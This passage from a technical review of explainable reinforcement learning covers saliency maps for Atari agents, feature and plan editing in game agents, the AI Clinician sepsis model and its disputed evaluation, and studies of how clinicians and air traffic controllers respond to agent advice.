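The scales all distinguish reporting an action from giving a reason for it, but they agree on little else. The statement about what would have happened without the cone is at the top of the situation awareness scale but at the bottom of Dazeley and colleagues' scale, because they count most questions about changed inputs as reactive. If the car had braked because it predicted that a pedestrian would step out, the explanation would rise from reactive to social on their scale, but it would still be a level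 2 answer to "why?" on the situation awareness scale.

These differences arise because each scale measures something different. Dazeley and colleagues grade an explanation by the kind of reason it gives, Sanneman and Shah by the question it answers, and Yan and colleagues by the vocabulary it uses. The standard's levels are based on what the maker has to provide. A request for a "level 3 explanation" is meaningless until someone names the scale and, under the standard, the intended reader as well.

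The driver behind the car has good reason to ask why it braked. That driver is a member of the general public, and none of the levels Winfield and colleagues describe for the public includes an answer.

### Do less expert readers need more abstract explanations?

Yan and colleagues reserve their most abstract level for domain experts and end users. This is a reasonable starting point, since a passer-by can't do much with a list of events in a programming language, but it doesn't hold as a general rule. Some domain experts and end users need more detail, and developers sometimes need the most abstract explanation.

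An accident investigator is an expert who needs every level of explanation. The standard's levels for investigators are cumulative, so a level 4 log contains the raw sensor inputs as well as the reasons for high-level decisions. In the Uber case, the sensor data showed that the car had detected the pedestrian, and the aim of avoiding erratic driving explained why it failed to brake. An investigator needed both to see that the system had registered the danger but could not act on it.

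Gimenez-Abalos (2024) points out in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* that a student learning how agents work may prefer the code to an abstract description, and that the most abstract description may be oversimplified and misleading.

A test with a cyclist shows how that can matter for safety. Kenny and colleagues had the driver switch on self-driving mode while approaching a cyclist, and the car stopped safely every time. The simple explanation "It stopped for the cyclist" would have been reassuring, but the display gave the "Close to cyclist" concept a probability below 1%. Over repeated tests, the driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. This caution was justified because the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate backup system had applied the brakes.

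The reading that helped the driver was reactive, the lowest level on the scale of Dazeley and colleagues, so the driver did not need a higher-level explanation. It helped because the researchers had put it in words a driver knows. A reader's expertise limits the vocabulary an explanation can use, but the kind of reason they need depends more on what they have to decide. The conversation that Dazeley and colleagues propose allows for this. A driver who asks why the car stopped for the cone has made a false assumption, and the right response is to go straight to the reactive level and correct it.

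### Which scales people have tried

Dazeley and colleagues present their levels as a conceptual model and have not built the full system, either in 2021 or in the version for reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues have a working prototype, but only for the implementation and design levels. They leave the domain level, meant for domain experts and end users, to future work, and they report no user study. The standard is in force, but Winfield and colleagues illustrate it with two fictional examples, a teddy bear and the cleaning robot.

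The situation awareness scale has the most evidence from human studies, partly because a way to measure situation awareness already existed. Researchers pause a simulated task at random moments and ask the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment on which of the three levels different explanation techniques support. Kenny and colleagues tested their explanations in an online study of 100 people, using recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. The explanations improved situation awareness in surprising situations and did not reduce it in ordinary ones.

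These experiments use the levels to measure what people know, not to test whether a particular level suits a particular reader. Another study by Kenny and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They showed replays from the test track to nine experts, all drivers or engineers at the self-driving company Motional, and to 30 members of the public. They asked everyone to choose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour before and after seeing the same explanations. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved, and the two groups changed their minds to a similar degree. With only nine experts, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

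## Developers: finding out what a game-playing agent responds to

Kenny and colleagues tested what their self-driving car was reacting to by removing the traffic cone and driving the same stretch again. Developers of game-playing agents can run tests like this thousands of times, because they can stop a game, change the screen and run the network again. Old Atari games suit this well. The agent receives the screen as pixels and outputs a preference for each joystick move. The developer wants to know which pixels affect those preferences and whether they should.

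### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for Atari agents by blurring one patch of the current frame at a time and leaving the earlier frames alone. If the patch contains the ball, the blur makes the ball's position less certain. A grey square would hide the ball too, but it would also add new edges and a new colour that the network might react to. The altered frame is

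$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is strongest at the pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to nothing around it, so the frame is blurry near that pixel and sharp everywhere else. The saliency of the patch is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

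where $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores the network gives the actions before it converts them to probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same run of frames with the last one blurred. If the blur changes the scores for left and right from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.4 and 1.2, the saliency is ½ × (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. The researchers repeated this for every fifth pixel and coloured the frame with the results. They made a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward.

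Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. According to the map, however, the agent responded to almost nothing except its own paddle while it set up the shot, not even to the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable. This explanation is plausible, and a developer could test it by changing the opponent.

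To test the method on a case where they already knew the answer, the researchers added hint pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong expert agent would make. They then trained agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. Both groups learned by imitation, not by trial and error. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that relied on them.

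The researchers then showed 31 non-expert students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relies on the hint | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Some of that increase could come from seeing the videos a second time, since no group watched the plain versions twice. Also, 13 students still did not choose the control agent, even though a row of lit-up dots at the edge of the screen is about as easy to read as a saliency map gets.

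Developers are more likely to use a map the way the researchers did with Ms. Pac-Man, which their agents played badly. The maps suggested that the agents tracked the corridors and ignored the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it was zero instead of a penalty when a ghost caught the agent.

### Marking only what bears on the move

The saliency score adds up the changes in every action's score, so it highlights anything that matters to the game, whether or not it is relevant to the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so older methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would improve a different bishop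 move without changing the value of the chosen one.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), changes the score in two ways. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when a piece disappears:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

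Here $s$ is the original position and $s'$ is the position without the piece. If removing the piece lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero, which rules out the white queen.

To deal with the black pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and works out shares for the remaining ones. It compares these before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The final score combines the two parts:

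$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as their relative standing changes. $S$ is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low.

Take the warehouse robot, with Q-values of 6.2 for left and 5.8 for right. Left has a share of 0.60. If covering part of the camera picture lowers both values by 2, a score based only on the drop in left's Q-value would be 2, but SARFA gives 0. If it lowers only left, by 1, left's share falls to 0.35 and SARFA gives about 0.39. (With just two actions $K$ is always 1, so the correction for other actions does nothing at this junction.)

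Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level players 15 chess puzzles, with or without a map showing which pieces mattered to the engine's move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did worse with either of the older saliency maps than with no map. This is probably the most important result in the table for anyone planning to show saliency maps to people.

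It is weaker evidence on whether SARFA suits developers. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move is a good hint for a puzzle, but it may not match what the engine computed. Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with the pieces that three stronger players had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for a developer, because if an agent wins for a strange reason, an accurate map should differ from the experts' choices.

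### Changing the game to test the story

Saliency maps need interpretation, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had interpreted them. It found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

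Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object. Moving a wall of bricks produces an ordinary game position, whereas blurring a patch produces a picture the game would never show. If the explanation is right, the agent should be able to handle the new position.

Atrey and colleagues' best-known case is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often drill a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, they slid the wall sideways. The highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and brightened when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore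 the pattern.

The other two stories concern Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, so the agent may have used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the display did matter. But the brightness of the display barely changed, and it was almost useless for predicting how much a change would hurt the agent's performance.

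Enemies also seemed to get brighter as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby ones. But over 1,000 frames, brightness had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness.

These tests cast doubt on inferring an explanation from a map more than on the explanations themselves. In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured brightness, not where the ball went or whether the agent escaped, so the Breakout agent might still aim at tunnels in some way that the maps do not reveal. A bright patch shows only that the agent's output is sensitive to something in that place. The ball would appear bright if the agent tracked its position, but also if the agent had memorised what to do when a few white pixels appear there. A developer would need another experiment to choose between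 these explanations.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can use saliency to predict what an agent responds to, then test the prediction. The researchers added up the saliency for each object in Breakout and compared agents trained with four algorithms. The bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. The researchers therefore predicted that changing the colour of the bricks would affect the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. When they made the change, those agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

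Such tests can show that an object matters, but nobody has an independent record of how the network uses it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software to test explanation methods against known answers. Every internal step of the rebuilt console is known, and gradient-based saliency methods can run on it. Researchers could then check whether a method finds the real cause of a pixel on the screen. This would still leave open whether the method works on a trained agent, whose workings are unknown.

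### Finding a feature and removing it

A developer with access to the agent's network can look for internal features that respond to particular objects. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin, so its estimate of future reward is close to an estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

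The researchers chose one hidden layer and worked out how much each part of its activity added to that estimate. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activity for the screen $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the estimate, the contributions are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x)$$

The calculation increases the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and measures how much each part raises or lowers the estimate along the way. These contributions add up exactly to the total change in the estimate. The researchers then grouped parts that tended to contribute together and labelled each group by looking at the screens where it was most active. This produced separate features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

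The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features helped to explain individual failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it stopped accounting for the buzzsaw while it was hidden, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to change course. The features also helped to explain a case that was not a failure, in which the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show what the method can find but not how often it succeeds.

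The stronger evidence comes from editing the network. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. Multiplying that activity by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves the rest. The researchers built this into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
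|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The label "buzzsaw feature" predicted which failures would rise and which would not, and the prediction was right. (Enemies can turn round, which may be why removing the left-moving feature also caused some collisions with enemies moving right.)

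These tools may work worst on the agents that most need inspecting, those that have learned too narrowly. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents finished nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones, and most of their features made little sense to the two researchers who rated them. Features were much easier to interpret in agents trained on 10,000 or more levels. However, the ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how an agent had been trained.

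In 2026, researchers are looking for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a layer's activity using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the resulting features with human-defined concepts, such as which shape an agent selected. A match does not show that the agent uses the feature. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which studies robots that follow written instructions, tests whether the network uses a feature by forcing that feature to a high value while the network runs.

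### Rewriting a plan

Features for coins and buzzsaws describe what is on the screen now. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied also has a plan for later moves. They chose not to use saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective. They tested the agent by altering its plan, which is much more demanding than removing a feature because the agent has to do something specific, not just fail.

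The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. Each probe had learned a direction in the network's activity for statements such as "the agent will never step here" or "the agent will step here from above". The researchers added the "never" direction at squares on the short route, and they added the direction for stepping onto the long route at its start. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

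Changes to the last layer had this effect in 98.8% of cases for routes the agent walks and 80.6% for routes along which it pushes a box. Because any large disturbance might knock an agent off its usual path, changes of similar size were also made in random directions, and these succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. In the first layer, the result for box routes was weaker, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random directions.

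In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the planned paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The weights between channels extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which makes room for another route.

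Wiping the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also wiped a random 37 of them, and the drop was still 41.3%. Using what they had learned, they then multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether editing could improve a network instead of just damaging it, and this one level is a hint that it can.

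All this takes a lot of skilled work, but AI systems can now do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network and the question of whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues, who included Chung. On average the team recovered 75.8% of the findings. It did better at finding signs of a plan than at the interventions that show whether the plan matters, and it missed that the search runs in both directions. A developer who delegates this work should therefore check the interventions most carefully.

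### Explaining a habit

The bugs that developers hear about are often an agent's habits, which can't be explained by looking at a single decision. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Any one of those choices might be fine, so the developer needs to know why the service plays the song so often.

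BXRL stands for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning. It treats a behaviour as a number $m(\pi)$ that a developer can calculate from the policy $\pi$, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the developer could collect situations in which the car is close behind another and use

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\big]$$

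The measure is the average probability, over those situations, that the car does something other than slow down. If there are three situations and the car slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the measure is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6. The developer can then ask why it is 0.6.

Because the measure depends smoothly on the network's weights, existing methods could in principle answer that question in several ways. One would identify the training experiences that raised the measure. Another would calculate how much each input, such as distance or relative speed, contributed to it, and a third would find the smallest change to the policy that lowers it. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt a method for each purpose but have not built any of them, so BXRL so far lets developers pose the question precisely but not answer it.

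Even defining a behaviour requires judgement. If the developer defines overtaking as pulling out 20 metres behind the next car, a policy that pulls out at 10 metres will score low even though it overtakes all the time.

### What a developer needs from an explanation

Developers use explanations to decide how to change the reward, the training or the network. An explanation that misdescribes the policy can lead them to the wrong fix, so fidelity matters more than ease of reading. The simplest way to get a faithful explanation is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The goal was always in the same corner during training, and inspecting the tree was enough to show that the agent had not learned the actual task.

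When nobody can read an agent directly, a developer has to test by experiment whether an explanation is faithful to the agent, so the explanation must be specific enough to test. "The agent gets confused near enemies" gives the developer nothing to alter. An explanation is more useful if it names an object, a feature or a set of weights and predicts what will happen when someone changes it, because an experiment can then show whether the prediction is wrong.

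Such accounts are long and technical, and so far they have mostly been used by the researchers who produced them. The students and chess players were not developers. But developers have a good reason to read the longer accounts. After Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature, they tested the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. It failed 32.2% of levels because of them, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent when the buzzsaws were visible. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and a developer who had read only the short explanation would not have known to look for them.

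## Doctors and air traffic controllers: advice to a person who must decide

A developer who doubts an explanation can change the game and run the agent again, but a doctor in intensive care can't undo one dose to try another. She has to decide whether to follow an agent's advice before anyone knows how the patient will respond. She may also have information that the agent lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, so a good explanation will sometimes lead her to reject the advice.

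Researchers have studied this situation closely in the treatment of sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Guidelines exist, but experts disagree about how much of each a particular patient needs, and when. This disagreement makes advice attractive, but it also means researchers usually can't say whether a doctor's dose was right.

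### Learning doses from hospital records

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers used the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital, so the agent learned from treatments doctors had already tried rather than by treating patients itself.

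The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They used the k-means clustering algorithm to sort similar steps into 750 groups, and treated each group as a state. Each action combined one of five fluid levels (none, or one of four ranges of increasing dose) with one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one.

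They then counted how often each treatment had led from each state to every other state. They used these counts to calculate the Q-value of every treatment in every state, picked the best treatment for each state, and repeated both steps until the choices stopped changing. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the agent could recommend only treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

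The result is a table with 750 rows and 25 columns, whereas *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had applied deep learning to the same problem. Anyone can look up a row, but the table can't be read like a small decision tree, because each row stands for a cluster of measurements with no medical name, and each Q-value condenses everything that later happened to the patients in it. To explain the policy as a whole, the researchers trained a second model to predict when the agent would recommend each drug, and ranked the variables by how much they contributed. A doctor can't use that ranking to find out why the agent recommends a certain dose for a particular patient.

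### Was the policy any good?

Trying an untested policy on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers estimated its value from the records of treatments that doctors had chosen. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the treatment the patient actually received in state $s_t$. The top of the fraction is the probability that the agent would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, the researchers assumed that the agent takes its recommended action 99% of the time. Suppose doctors give the recommended dose to one in five patients in a certain state. Each step on which the doctor gave that dose multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.2, or about 5, so three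 such steps multiply it by about 120. A single step on which the doctor gave something else cuts the weight to almost nothing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the patients whose doctors agreed with the agent at nearly every step.

The agent's policy scored 84.5 on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, and the doctors' own treatment scored 56.9. Because survival counts as +100 and death as −100, these scores correspond very roughly to 8% and 22% of patients dying. This conversion ignores the discount, and 16.4% of the patients actually died under the doctors' treatment. Such a large improvement from adjusting two familiar treatments is a reason to examine the estimate closely.

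Jeter and colleagues did so in 2019 and noticed that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can happen. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so the records of those patients get weights near zero when a no-treatment policy is evaluated. Most of the deaths and their penalties then disappear from the average.

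In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, and that this bias cannot explain their agent's score. If it did, the agent would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, using data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

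The reply answers the suggestion that the agent had only learned to withhold drugs, but it does not restore confidence in the estimate. If a method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors, its ranking of another policy above them is weak evidence that the other policy is good. The records are also incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that these models assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that nothing outside the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That is rarely true. For example, a doctor may hold back fluid because of something she saw at the bedside and did not record.

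Komorowski and colleagues said in 2019 that their system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. The review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

A faithful explanation is not enough for a doctor, because it could describe exactly how the table produced a recommendation that was based on a biased estimate.

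### What doctors did with the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer data and watched 24 intensive care clinicians, including 15 senior physicians, use it while thinking aloud. Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from the records. The researchers had picked these patients because the agent's advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

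The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. For the second, they saw only a recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced which state the patient was placed in. For the fourth, they saw a recommendation and a chart of five possible treatments, with the agent's score for each and how often doctors had used it.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than without it, and said that this version increased their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the agent about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% without its advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher ratings.

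The recordings of what clinicians said were more informative than the rates of agreement. The researchers found four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without letting the advice change it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it |
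| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

A clinician who negotiated might agree to a vasopressor but first try fluid and see whether it worked. Others accepted the drug but not the dose. One physician compared a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That dose came from how the designers had divided fluid into ranges and had nothing to do with the patient. Eleven clinicians mentioned wanting to examine the patient further, for instance by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help.

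Nobody knew whether the agent was right, so the seven clinicians who ignored its advice should not be counted as failures. Two of the seven were not senior physicians, while both clinicians in the "trust" group were, so those who ignored the advice were not simply the most experienced.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic problem with the chart of measurements. It showed how the agent had grouped the patient, but not why the agent preferred one treatment for that group. One clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value, should lead to fluid and not vasopressor, and went against the advice. The chart could not have explained this, because the recommendation came from the Q-values in a row of the table, and the measurement only helped to select that row.

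### Bare advice and explained advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used a larger sample to test whether explanations change prescriptions. The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the variables that mattered most to it. For each patient, the researchers compared the doses prescribed with each type of advice to the doses prescribed without any.

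| What doctors saw | Average change in fluid (ml/h) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The agent's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| The agent's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Doctors' prescriptions changed by a statistically significant amount in response to the agent's advice, with or without an explanation, but not in response to other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation did not change prescriptions any more than the advice alone.

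Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The bare advice may already have persuaded everyone who was willing to change their decision, or a list of variables may give too little information to persuade a doctor. Doctors making one demanding decision after another may also decide early whether to pay attention to explanations. Several participants commented that the listed variables did not make physiological sense to them. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so studies that only ask people for their opinion may not show how explanations affect their decisions.

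The study measured how much doses changed, not whether they improved. An explanation could draw doctors towards good recommendations and away from bad ones without altering the average change in dose. To detect this, researchers need to know which recommendations are bad.

### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The same research group therefore wrote some bad recommendations and tested them on doctors. They built a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each saw six patients and prescribed doses. A large screen then showed them a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and they could revise their doses. Four of the recommendations were reasonable and two were dangerous, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.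 Doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues report that doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes those on which doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would have stopped them. Without that assumption, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so doctors might well miss a larger share of ordinary-sized errors.

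A doctor can stop unsafe advice and still be influenced by it. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's decision. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the dangerous dose.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used these data to find out whether doctors turned to the explanations when something looked wrong. The screen showed four explanations at once:

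- a sentence on how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of a change in dose on short-term mortality
- the five most important variables
- the three patients in the training data who had influenced the advice most

Doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to assess this difference. Festor and colleagues also report that doctors did not look back at the monitor or the chart significantly more often after unsafe advice.

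The results show that doctors can usually recognise an extreme dose from their own knowledge, but the experiment didn't test whether an explanation that exposed a fault would help them catch errors. The researchers used the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or dangerous, because varying them would have required a much larger experiment. The explanations therefore couldn't reveal which kind of advice a doctor was looking at, and a doctor who skipped them missed nothing useful.

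### A closed zone and an aircraft

In air traffic control, an agent also proposes actions while a person remains responsible. The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between explanations for developers, for the people who use the system in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) reports an early attempt to explain such an agent. The agent steers one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a closed circular zone of radius 5 nautical miles in the middle. At each step, it turns the aircraft five degrees left or right or keeps its heading. It loses 200 points for entering the zone and gains up to 200 for leaving the square close to its target.

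The explanation is a bar chart of how sensitive the agent's highest Q-value is to each input:

$$\text{Saliency} = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s}$$

A tall bar means a slight change in that input would change the expected return a lot. On a sample flight, the bars for the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed the zone, and the bar for the distance to the target was the tallest near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the agent's priorities from safety to reaching its goal.

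That reading needs testing, because the zone is always in the same place in the simulation they describe. The network therefore couldn't learn how a different position would matter, and its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may have little to do with avoiding the zone. A developer could check by moving the zone and watching whether the aircraft still goes round it, much as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout. The chart also shows only what affects the value of the best action, not what makes turning left better than turning right.

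Mehmeti and colleagues did not show the charts to any controllers, and it is unclear how a controller would use them. A tall bar for a zone that the aircraft is about to pass adds little to what she can already see on the radar screen. She would probably rather know how close the aircraft will come to the zone, how many miles going around the other side would add, and what would happen if another aircraft were already on that route. The simulation has only one aircraft, so it doesn't cover that last case.

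*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026), a thesis at TU Wien, comes closer to what controllers deal with. It tests three methods for explaining agents that keep aircraft apart. The first marks the other aircraft that most influence the agent's decision. The second maps the actions the agent would choose in different situations. The third uses an agent built from several specialised parts, with readable rules that show whether it is currently prioritising its route or evasion.

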